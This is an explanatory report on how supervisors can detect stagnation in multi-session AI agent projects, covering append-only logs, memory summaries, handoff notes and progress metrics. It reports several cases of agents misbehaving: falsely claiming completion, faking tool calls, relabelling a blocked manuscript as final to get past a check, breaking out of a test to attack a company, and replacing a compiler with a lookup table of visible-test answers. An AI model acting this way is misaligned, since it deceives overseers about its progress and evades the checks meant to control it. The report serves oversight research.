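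In a later Anthropic harness, described in March 2026, a separate agent did the testing because the engineer had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was mediocre. The testing agent clicked through the running application as a user would and checked it against criteria that both agents had agreed on before the work began. In a music program, it found that the record button switched on and off but recorded no sound.

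With a newer model, Opus 4.6, the engineer moved this evaluation from the end of each stage to the end of the build. That makes sense when the model needs less correction, but it leaves a supervisor with fewer intermediate results to compare.

Mishra-Sharma suggests adding known limitations and a table of the product's accuracy at key checkpoints to the progress file. The accuracy table is the part of the file most likely to expose stagnation, because the lists of completed tasks and failed approaches grow whether or not the product improves.

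He also describes a loop for catching premature claims of completion. Whenever the agent announces that it has finished, the loop asks whether it really has, and the agent often replies that the work falls short and continues. In his example, the loop can ask up to 20 times, and the target is 0.1% accuracy. The agent can change its answer about the same work a moment later, which is a good reason to attach a measurement to any claim of completion.

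### Version history

Most software projects use a version-control program such as Git. Each time an agent commits a change, Git stores the exact contents of the files along with the agent's message describing the change, so a commit contains both kinds of record. Mishra-Sharma, who could follow his agent's commits from his phone, also suggests forbidding any commit that makes a passing test fail.

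The main advantage of version history is that a supervisor doesn't have to choose the right measure at the start. Someone who thinks of a better test in the third week can run it on versions from the first week. Mishra-Sharma asked Claude to reconstruct the solver's accuracy over the course of the project, and the resulting chart shows how the solver reached an error below 1%. Lyu and colleagues similarly ran hidden tests on saved versions of their agents' programs. This works only if the old versions still run, and testing thousands of them can take a lot of computing. Counting the lines that each commit adds or deletes takes much less, but it measures activity more than progress.

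Version history can also omit some of the sessions that are most informative to a supervisor looking for stagnation. If an agent tries something for an hour, gives up and restores the old files, it may leave no commit. Yang and colleagues point out that SWE-chat may underrepresent failed sessions because sessions with abandoned results may leave no committed logs.

Agents can also delete history. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands in SWE-chat that matched a pattern for irreversible actions, such as deleting whole folders or forcing a rewritten history onto the server. These were only 0.3% of all actions, and many may have been harmless. But over thousands of sessions, agents have many opportunities to erase something a supervisor will need, so at least one copy of the history should be kept where they can't change it.

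### Append-only logs and what software can compute from them

An append-only log is a record that the harness can add entries to, but whose existing entries nobody can change. *Research-Native by Construction* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes how such logs are used in AFS, a platform for AI agents that do scientific research. An AFS project can take tens of hours and dozens of runs, each roughly equivalent to a session. AFS's developers wrote the paper and report no benchmark, so it explains how the logs work but not how well they work.

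Whenever an agent in AFS uses a tool, the platform adds the full result to the session's log. The agent's context window is only a view of this log. When the window fills up, AFS replaces older results with short markers, and the agent can recover the full text from the log. If the agent reads the same file again, the new copy replaces the old one in the window, but the log keeps both. AFS removes a failed result from the window only if the log contains it, because an agent that can't see a failure may assume nobody has tried the idea.

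For important decisions, such as fixing a research plan before an experiment, AFS also makes tampering detectable. Each row of the record contains a hash, a short code computed from the text of the previous row. If someone edits an old row, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next row. This check can detect a changed entry, but not one that was false when it was written.

These precautions respond to things agents have done. When AFS blocked one agent from finalizing a manuscript that still needed revision, the agent saved it again with a label marking it as final and noted the workaround in the record. Smyth and colleagues cite a more serious case from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In an incident where agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A transcript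 is usually better evidence than an agent's report, but only if the agent can't write to it directly.

Once a reliable log exists, software can compute the project's state from it. In AFS, an agent lists the conditions that would count as answering a research question before work on it begins. The platform later searches the records for evidence on each condition and counts how many the agents have met. It recounts whenever the number is needed instead of storing a total that could go out of date.

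A computed total can still be wrong. In one project, an agent reported that it had met 11 of 12 conditions, but the platform counted zero. The agent had supplied evidence for all 12 but had put the question number in front of each condition's name, so none of the names matched the list. No error appeared until a later agent tried to write the paper and AFS blocked it for having no conditions met. When a report and a computed total disagree, a supervisor should investigate before assuming the agent was wrong.

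### Two counters in AFS

AFS also checks for sessions that have stopped doing anything useful. After each turn (one model response and its tool calls), the platform computes a fingerprint, a short code that represents the state of the project's workspace and a shared notes area. If the fingerprint is the same as before the turn, the turn made no lasting change, however much text the agent wrote.

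Two counters use this check. "Repeat" counts turns that have exactly the same wording and tool calls as the previous turn and leave no lasting change. AFS warns the agent when this counter reaches three and aborts the session at six. "Stall" counts consecutive turns without lasting change, whatever the agent says in them. It triggers a notice every fifteen turns but never aborts the session. The invented examples below show how the two counters would respond.

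| What the agent does | Repeat | Stall | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same search in the same words, over and over | Rises to 6 | Stays below 15 | Warning at 3, abort at 6 |
| Reads a different file each turn for 40 turns and changes nothing | Stays at 0 | Rises to 40 | Notices at 15 and 30 |
| Adds one line to a file in the workspace each turn for 40 turns | Stays at 0 | Stays at 0 | None |

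The stall counter never stops an agent, because an agent may have good reasons to leave the files alone, such as reading or waiting for a long calculation. Wang and colleagues had also learned from an earlier version of AFS, which stopped agents when they failed a quality check. In their transcripts, agents failed such a check in 87 cases and later passed it in only 11 of them. They concluded that stopping an agent does not repair its work, and now pass the results of these checks to a reviewer.

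The fingerprint's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that any change resets the stall counter, whether it is a useful repair, a new bug or a note that the agent is stuck. In the invented project, the agent changed the code in every session, so AFS might never have issued a notice. An agent that makes a change and then undoes it also looks active, because each step changes the fingerprint. A harness could compare the latest fingerprint with all earlier ones to detect a return to an old state, but a single altered comment would defeat that check.

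Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the counters can miss busy sessions. One of their sessions reached turn 153 and used 17.5 million tokens. They say that AFS had no spending limit that could have stopped it, but not whether it was stagnating.

Both counters apply to turns within one session. AFS also has a check that compares sessions. Its developers added this check after a writing agent received too little material for a paper. The agent explained the problem in a report and stopped. AFS marked the session as completed because the agent had produced every file the platform required. The coordinating agent then gave the same material to the writing agent in a new session, and the writing agent reached the same conclusion. A rule that counted failures would have missed this lack of progress because AFS had recorded both sessions as successful.

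When an agent reports that it is blocked, AFS now takes a fingerprint of the agent's instructions and of all project results except the agent's own, because each new report of being blocked would look like a change. AFS won't start the agent again until the instructions or the other results have changed. When it refuses, it lists three options: change the material, change the instructions or ask a person.

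This check detects a simple form of stagnation across sessions, but only if the agent reports that it is blocked. An agent that wrote a poor paper from the same thin material would not trigger it.

It is hard to judge how useful any of this is in practice, because the developers have not tested AFS with each mechanism switched off and don't report how often the counters give warnings or how often those warnings are right. Every result for which they recorded the model comes from one model family, DeepSeek V4.

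### What a log must hold to expose stagnation

A supervisor can keep a useful log without a platform like AFS. One row per session can be enough if it contains the right information. A row for session 8 of the invented project, with some details added, might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for session 8 | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal measure | 136 of 200 hidden tests pass, down from 137 | The harness |
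| Attempts and their results | Rewrote the date parser; 10 tests fixed and 11 broken, listed by name | The agent describes the attempt, the harness adds the results |
| Reversals | 6 of the 10 fixed tests had passed in an earlier session | A script that compares sessions |
| Failed approaches | A faster parser broke 14 tests, so the agent removed it; link to the saved version | The agent, with results from the harness |

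The log should also record how the harness calculated the goal measure, so that a supervisor can tell whether the method changed between rows. In an AFS project on a standard physics problem, the plan specified a weighted calculation, but the first draft of the paper used the result of an unweighted one. Only the unweighted result met the project's accuracy criterion. Four rounds of automated review missed the switch before a person caught it.

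If the harness couldn't run the measure after a session, the row should record that failure rather than a zero or the last value. Otherwise, a broken test system could look like a plateau. AFS follows a similar rule for costs and records an unknown price as unknown.

Results of hidden tests also need to stay out of the progress file, because the agent could read them there. The supervisor can keep the full log separately and give the agent only the results of tests it is allowed to see.

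A log entry should make clear what an attempt's result applies to. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents report the version they tested and the test conditions, and list separately what still needs checking. In one of their cases, a plugin passed a test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. An accurate entry would have recorded that the simulated test passed and that startup in the real program still needed checking. The log should also include attempts that left no change in the code, since version history may not contain them.

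Reversals are visible only if the log records results for each test by name. Suppose a test starts passing in session 2, fails again in session 5, and passes once more in session 8. The agents in sessions 2 and 8 can both report a successful repair, and the agent in session 5 may not know that it broke anything. A short script that compares each test's results across sessions will find the pattern. If most new fixes are to tests that had already been fixed before, the project is probably stagnating, even though the agent in every session has something to report.

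Failed approaches are the hardest part for software to record, because only the agent can report what it was trying to do. Its explanation of why something failed may also be wrong. One agent in SWE-chat attributed a silent player to a particular audio component, although its tests had not isolated that component. If the log records such an explanation as a fact, later sessions may avoid an approach that would have worked. The log should therefore keep what happened separate from the suspected reason, and link to the saved version so that a later session can try again. This is especially important when each session writes its notes from the previous session's notes, since a later session may restate a guess as a fact.

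In AFS, when an agent records a lesson nearly identical to an existing one, the platform raises a counter on the old entry instead of adding a new one. After five recordings, it flags the entry as a defect that someone should fix. In a stagnating project, a counter like this could show that sessions keep running into the same obstacle, even if each agent describes it as a new discovery.

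## Memory summaries and what is lost between sessions

A complete log helps a supervisor, but an agent seldom reads all of it when a session starts. The agent usually reads something much shorter, such as a handoff note, a compaction summary or a few search results from stored notes. If this text omits a lesson, the agent has to learn it again, perhaps by repeating an experiment that already failed.

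### From a failed attempt to a later decision

Suppose an agent discovers in session 3 that a faster date parser breaks 14 tests. For this lesson to help in session 9, the agent has to write it down correctly in session 3, and the lesson has to stay in memory while later sessions add and rewrite notes. When the agent returns to the parser in session 9, the harness or a search has to bring the lesson into the conversation, and the agent has to act on it.

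An agent can summarize a failure incorrectly even when it has just seen it. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested agents on puzzle games, some of which let a legal move make a level unsolvable without warning. In one game, the agent frees boards by moving their screws into a few spare holes, and it loses the level if it fills every hole without freeing a board. The researchers restarted GPT-5.6 Sol after each of 24 failures at this game, and in one version of the test they gave it its own summary of the failed attempt. In all 24 summaries, the agent blamed missed clicks or things it hadn't observed. It never mentioned that the spare holes had run out, and in 15 summaries it said to continue the failed attempt.

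In 79% of the retries, the agent ended in the same dead end. Agents that kept the full history of the failed attempt did no better than agents with no memory. They didn't work out what had gone wrong, even though the history contained the evidence.

An agent may also read a correct lesson and ignore it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments. A file of instructions and findings, carried over from one run to the next, included a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) makes the model overfit and an instruction not to test this again. The agent tested it at least six more times, reasoning that the context was different. In a second system, where one experiment took 9 to 19 hours, agents wasted about five experiments on configurations already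 recorded as failures. Chandran and colleagues believe that the file made such repeats rarer, but they report no comparison without it.

The opposite mistake is to trust a result that is out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents did one task and then a similar one after the software had changed. They checked what the software had stored after their first write in only 30% of runs, and succeeded in 46%. When the researchers instead supplied a hand-written history in which an agent had checked its result, the agents copied that check in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. A handoff note may therefore work better if it describes how the last session verified a result as well as the result itself.

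*MemDev-Bench* (2026) traces 115 coding failures to memory. The agents tended to apply a stored solution without reconsidering whether it fit the current task, and some kept using it after new evidence contradicted it.

An agent cannot tell from a bare instruction such as "do not retry" whether the warning still applies. Keeping the evidence with the lesson may help. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents did better with lessons from failed runs than with lessons from successful ones, and best with both. But when the memory held lessons without their sources, using only lessons from failed runs produced the most regressions, at 9.3% and 9.4% in the two test environments.

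### Locating the fault in AgingBench

Losses in storage and retrieval are harder to see, because the agent has no sign that anything is missing. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures these losses. The latest version covers 6 scenarios, 10 memory systems and 6 models, with histories of 50 to 200 sessions. Each session is a conversation between a user and an assistant about, for example, a research project, a household budget or a codebase. The researchers plant facts in the early sessions and similar facts about other people or projects in later ones. At regular checkpoints they ask the assistant for a name or number, and a script scores the answer.

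One paper distinguishes four kinds of memory decline. Compression removes a fact from memory, usually because a summary or a rewrite drops it. Interference leaves the fact in place but surrounds it with similar ones, so the agent might give an uncle's library card number instead of the user's. Revision errors occur when a value has changed but the agent answers with an old version. Maintenance losses follow an operational event, which in the paper's experiments is a change of the model that writes the memory.

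The table shows results for five of the memory systems with the model GPT-6 Luna, measured at session 50.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost to similar entries | Changed values answered with another version | Extra facts lost after a model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% | – |
| SimpleMem (extracts facts, then searches them) | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |
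| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarized | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

Each figure is an average over 18 histories, and the results varied a lot between them. The 24% in the last column, for example, has a standard deviation of 50 points. The losses from summaries also depend on the length of the summaries, which the researchers limited to about 2% of the conversation being summarized.

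A memory that keeps everything rarely loses a fact but often returns an outdated value. A summary usually has the current value but omits many facts that never changed. In a long project, an agent's summary could therefore include its current task but omit an early failure.

A running summary can lose a fact without anyone deciding to remove it. In one example, a user mentioned loyalty to a skincare brand in session 4. By session 30, newer material had pushed the line recording this from 40% to 93% of the way through the summary. In each of the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its word limit, so the harness cut text from the end, and the line disappeared. A summary could easily lose a lesson about a failed approach in the same way, since agents have little reason to mention an approach they are avoiding.

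The same fact disappeared from the notebook more abruptly when the older model GPT-4o mini maintained the notes. In a single update, the model deleted 86 notes and left five. It later answered confidently with a brand that the user's former roommate liked.

Zhu and colleagues find where a failure started by replacing parts of the memory with perfect substitutes. They first replace retrieval, so that whatever the agent searches for, it receives every stored entry relevant to the question, including misleading ones. If it now answers correctly, its own retrieval was at fault. If it doesn't, the researchers replace the stored entries with the original passages from the conversations. If that corrects the answer, it points to a fault in how the entries were written or later rewritten. If the agent is still wrong, it had the evidence and misused it.

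When asked which bank worked with a user's budgeting app, six of seven systems gave the same wrong answer. Perfect retrieval corrected three of them. The other three needed the original passages because they had not stored the right information in a usable form.

A supervisor can do a rough version of this without special software. When a session repeats a failed approach, the supervisor can check whether the project's log records the failure, whether the stored notes still include the lesson, and whether the session's transcript shows the agent reading it.

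A stronger model helps only with the stages that it carries out. At session 50, an agent with a notebook answered 19% of the questions about planted facts when it used GPT-4o mini and 87% when it used GPT-6 Luna. The system that summarized older sessions answered 7% with GPT-4o mini and 2% with GPT-6 Luna, because no reader can recover a fact that is no longer in memory.

Upgrading a model partway through a project can increase the loss of stored facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a memory summary from Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts lost was 64 percentage points higher than in runs without the change. It would be sensible to save a copy of the notes before an upgrade and compare it with the later version.

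The finding most relevant to stagnation is about counting. The researchers gave GPT-6 Luna entire histories of 200 sessions and asked it about values that had changed several times.

| Versions of the value | Current value correct | Previous value correct | Number of versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 20 | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| 30 | 83% | 64% | 6% |

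An agent faces a similar question when it has to count how often earlier sessions tried to fix a fault. GPT-6 Luna is a small model, and a stronger one may count better, but a script could count the attempts exactly. Zhu and colleagues likewise suggest keeping such values in structured form and updating them when memory is written.

These tests may also overstate how well the memory systems work, because the agent can tell from a direct question what to look for. When the researchers asked for something that depended on a fact without naming it, such as an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy fell, and most of the failed replies looked complete. An agent starting a session faces this harder kind of task, because nobody asks it whether an approach has failed before.

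### Summarizing the record and summarizing a summary

A note can also lack a lesson because its writer hasn't learned it yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studies this in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each attempt, which Liu calls a life, the agent reads a screen, replies with a few short actions and sees what happens. It isn't told the goal, but five marks on the screen show its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches.

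One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has first made one further move. An agent exploring this world sees lamps change and lives end, and has to work out why. The starting values and the winning sequence of moves differ from life to life, so only the rules are worth passing on.

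For each world, the designer wrote the rules in a note of at most 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the note and 0.6% without it, so a note that short can be useful.

Liu then compared one agent that played eight lives in a single conversation with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent did in its third. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. On average, the chain's scores were still rising in the last life, so it was improving slowly but had not stagnated.

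The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: the agent changes, the notes are short, and each note builds on the previous one. Liu added two conditions to separate the effects of these differences. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in lives 5 to 8 on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| What a new life starts with | What the writer of the note could read | Average marks out of 5 |
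|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| The same agent's whole conversation | No note | 4.24 |

Changing the agent made no difference, since a new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played all the lives. Cutting the record to 300 characters a single time lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarizing a full record.

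These shares come from the worst worlds for each model, which may exaggerate the benefit, because a world can be among them partly through bad luck in the chain's runs. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%.

Giving the writer better instructions barely helped. On the ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the plain request, 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note. With 1,500 characters available, a plain note led to a score of 3.83, and a request to mark what was verified and record unexplained observations led to 3.49.

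Liu's explanation is that the writer lacks the necessary evidence, because an agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives. After one life, the relevant observations look like unimportant details, so the writer leaves them out, and the next agent can't compare them with its own. A ledger has a place for the rule, but the writer doesn't know the rule yet. A longer note helps because it has room for some of those details, even though nobody yet knows what they mean.

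When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, but the next note repeated 60% of them and corrected 16%. An incorrect explanation of why an approach failed could persist in a project's notes in the same way.

The loss also depended on how long a world took to learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, and about one mark in worlds that the single agent solved after the fourth life or never solved. If real projects behave similarly, running notes will work well for faults that an agent can diagnose in one session and badly for faults that take several.

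Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in software engineering. Reading the full record helps only if the agent can interpret it, and the agents in the screw puzzle could not.

### When the code carries over too

Liu's agents inherited only a note or a record. In a software project, the next session also inherits the code, which contains much of what earlier sessions learned. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much a note adds when the next session already has the code.

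The researchers gave an agent 75 real programming problems with official tests and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This produced 181 interrupted jobs. A second agent then took over the same files. Besides the files, it received either nothing, the raw trace of the first agent's actions and their results, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields for items such as changed files, test evidence and remaining uncertainty. The first agent was always a Qwen model, and three models served as successors.

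| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% solved, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Code and raw trace | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Code and free notes | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Code and structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

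Any information about the earlier work saved the successor agent a lot of effort. Median savings ranged from 20% to 59% of events, where an event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool. The information had less effect on whether the successor solved the problem. The gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral, while the raw trace helped all three models.

The solve rates are inflated because in 61 of the 181 jobs the code already passed the official tests, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Among the 110 jobs that still needed work, no model solved more than 28.2% with any kind of handoff. Gemma did slightly worse on these jobs with notes than without them.

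Neither kind of note was consistently better. In one case, only the agent with structured notes succeeded, because its notes recorded the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the last test had passed, and the agent using them failed, while agents with free notes or the raw trace succeeded. KC and Budathoki also saw successor agents trust a mistaken interpretation and continue along an unproductive path, despite instructions to verify the notes.

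Each of these jobs involved a single handover, and the models were fairly small, so the study can't show what happens after fifty handovers. At least with one handover, missing notes mainly meant extra work for the agents. A project could continue this way for a long time while its supervisor saw only that the agents were busy.

### What a rebuilt summary costs

Most harnesses that use summaries keep a running summary, updating it each time from the previous version and the latest work. Liu recommends storing the raw record, which an append-only log already does, and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. According to Liu, this takes up storage rather than context, because the next agent still receives a short note.

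That is true for the agent doing the work, but a writer who summarizes from the full record has to read far more. Over a project of 50 equally long sessions, updating a running summary means reading 50 sessions' worth of material, while starting from the full record each time means reading 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275. Ten sessions of 100,000 tokens also fill a million-token context window. After that, the writer has to search the record or work from excerpts, which may omit the details that make a pattern visible.

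One way to reduce the reading is to keep a running summary and rebuild it from the record only every tenth session. Over 50 sessions, this requires reading 195 sessions' worth of material, about four times as much as a running summary alone. None of these studies tested such a schedule. If nobody kept the record, a longer running note is the next best choice. In Liu's ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better with a 1,500-character running note than with a 300-character rebuilt one, though GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse.

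Passing on the raw trace can also use fewer tokens than its length suggests. In KC and Budathoki's study, the opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with a raw trace, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes. But a successor given the trace explored so much less than one given only the code that the total number of tokens it processed fell by at least half. For Qwen, free notes reduced the total further, to 602,000 tokens compared with 811,000 for the trace, although these figures exclude the tokens used to write the notes.

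Keeping a running summary can cost more than searching the raw history. In AgingBench, with GPT-6 Luna and 18 histories, the summary cost at least $3.90 and the search cost at least $1.30.

A simple comparison of runs with and without compaction can mislead supervisors. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a software benchmark in which none of the 71 runs with compaction passed, while 8.9% of the runs without it did. Compaction may have caused failures, but runs that are already in trouble also tend to last longer and so need it more often.

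### An accurate summary can hide repeated failure

A summary can describe the current task correctly and still omit that the project keeps failing at it. After session 8 of the invented project, a writer who saw only the previous note and that session could accurately report ten fixed tests without knowing that six of them had passed before.

This is an inference, because these studies measured what agents retained and how well they did afterward, not whether anyone could detect stagnation. But their findings support it. A repeated failure is a pattern across sessions, and Liu's chains passed on that kind of knowledge badly. Recognizing one also involves counting, which GPT-6 Luna did badly even with the full history. In the delta run that Lyu and colleagues studied, the summaries identified the agent's current repair exactly while the project stalled.

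Supervisors should therefore not treat a handoff note, even an accurate one, as evidence of progress. They should also keep the count of repeated failures outside the text that agents summarize, so that it isn't lost. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes such a count for teams of search agents. It is much like the count AFS keeps for repeated lessons, except that each matching failure also strengthens the warning against trying again. Failures are easy to match when they involve a named test, but hard to match when two sessions describe the same obstacle in different words.

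Who writes the record also matters. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes having a separate agent write it from the files of the finished attempt, so that the record doesn't depend on the failed agent's account. That might have helped with the screw puzzle, where the agent blamed its clicks, though a second agent could make the same mistake.

Even a correct record won't help if the agent ignores it, as the agent at Amazon did. Before an expensive experiment starts, a harness could search the log for the same settings and, if it finds an earlier failure, prompt the agent to explain why it should run the experiment again.

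A supervisor can also test a handoff note by giving it to a fresh agent and asking which approaches have failed, how often, and under what conditions. Comparing the answers with the log shows what the note has lost. Poor answers are a reason to rebuild the note from the log before more sessions rely on it. Even if the answers are good, the next session may not use the information.

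## Progress metrics and rules for declaring a plateau

Notes and logs describe what happened in each session. To judge whether the project is still improving, a supervisor also needs a metric that is comparable across sessions and a rule for deciding when that metric has been flat for too long. The metric can rise while the product gets worse, and a rule strict enough to catch every stall will usually stop some projects just before they improve.

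### What makes a metric usable across sessions

Pass rates from different sessions are comparable only if they are measured on the same tests. After session 10 of the invented project, 137 of 200 tests pass, or 68.5%. If an agent added 50 easy tests that the program already passes, the rate would rise to 187 of 250, or 74.8%, with no change to the program. Running any new tests on the old saved versions as well keeps the rates comparable across the whole history.

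Faults in the testing software can also distort scores. Lyu and colleagues had to rescore 294 saved versions because of such faults. On one task, the official test script stopped at the first failure, so most tests never ran. Correcting this raised the lone agent's score from 57.5% to 92.2%. On another, the test environment lacked a program it needed, and every version from all ten runs scored zero. A sudden drop or a perfectly flat line is therefore a reason to check the test system before blaming the agent.

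One measurement per session is the minimum. More frequent measurements help show when progress changed, but a version saved in the middle of an edit may not work at all. In one run on lightningcss, the version saved at the one-hour mark passed 0.7% of the hidden tests, far fewer than the versions just before and after it. Scoring only committed versions should avoid most of these misleading drops.

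A metric should also track the goal closely, though few track it perfectly. Late in the delta run, the agent was fixing real faults that the hidden tests hardly covered.

Finally, a progress metric shouldn't depend on the agent's own account. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks. The harness checked each claim that a task was complete and made the agent continue if the claim was wrong. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra declared completion 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. Repeated claims from the same failed runs inflate that figure, but a supervisor counting completion claims would still have learned very little about progress.

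### Task counts, tests and partial credit

| Measure | Does the scale stay fixed? | Tie to the goal | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks marked done | Only if nobody adds, splits or deletes tasks | Depends on the list | The agent, unless the harness checks each task |
| Visible tests | Yes, if the agent can't edit them | Can weaken as the agent works to pass them | The harness, but the agent knows what it checks |
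| Hidden tests | Yes | Depends on what the tests cover | The harness |
| Graded partial credit | Yes, if the weights don't change | Depends on the choice of parts and weights | The harness, if the grader is hidden |

Task counts are the cheapest measure and the weakest, since they can keep growing through a stall, as in the invented project.

Visible tests help the agent, even if they are an imperfect measure of progress. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents carried out a series of requests on the same code. Two models scored 4 to 5 points higher when the tests for earlier requests were visible, partly because the tests protected existing behavior and partly because they revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. However, access to the tests does not guarantee a high score. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) has agents build whole code libraries from a written description.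 Showing them every grading test raised the overall score a lot, but not above 60%.

For a supervisor, hidden tests are the better instrument, but a goal doesn't always divide into hundreds of small tests. If the only result is pass or fail for the whole job, the score stays at zero until the last session and the project looks stagnant from the start. Graded partial credit avoids this. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the earlier version of the benchmark, has 46 tasks such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment. Its grader divides each task into parts, gives each part a score r between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and takes the weighted average:

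R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a task has two preparatory parts, each with weight 1, and a final goal with weight 2. An agent that finishes one preparatory part, half of the other and a quarter of the final goal scores (1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.5. On many of the tasks, most of the weight goes to hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields or missing values, so an agent can't do well by fitting its code to the examples.

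Seventeen models made 782 runs on these tasks. Only 50 runs reached the pass mark of 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491, or 62.8%, made partial progress that a pass/fail grade would have recorded as failure. On 30 tasks in the newer version where agents had to reproduce the behavior of a scientific or engineering program, the average score was 0.221 with pass/fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit.

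A partial-credit score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a tenth of the effort remains. In the earlier version, 90 runs ended between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice as many as passed, so whatever stopped those agents was evidently hard to get past. Recording the score of each part alongside the average would be sensible.

### How a score can rise while the goal does not

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can mislead. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements. For a database program, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query.

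Each run had many steps. In each one, an agent worked on the code for up to 10 minutes (20 for compilers), and an outer program then chose which version to continue from. These runs are closer to a project of many sessions than most of the experiments described so far, although they typically took only two to four hours.

Nearly all agents ended with almost perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 points below its visible score under all three methods of choosing the next version. The gap tended to grow with program size. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit is loose (R²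 = 0.21), so size alone doesn't predict the gap well for any one project.

In the clearest failure, on the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a real compiler and later replaced it with a table of precomputed answers to the visible tests.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The outer program kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A chart of visible test scores would have shown the project's largest gain when the lookup table replaced the compiler.

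Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the work it is meant to measure. The term fits the lookup table, but such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. A gap shows that the visible score overstates progress, but a supervisor shouldn't treat it as proof of cheating, because an honest agent that struggles to combine features would show the same gap.

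Continuing for longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several setups the largest gaps grew. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task. The safest course is to plot both scores. If the visible score keeps rising while the hidden score is flat, the project has probably stalled.

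This works only while the agent can't see the hidden results. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. The researchers scored the result with 222 tests that operate a demo page, because the library does nothing until a page uses it. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run these tests and see the names of failed tests but couldn't read their code. The researchers then checked whether four features of the table, such as sorting and column resizing, really worked through the library.

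| Use of the tests | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where at least one part didn't work through the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had no access | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Agent had access and ran them | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |
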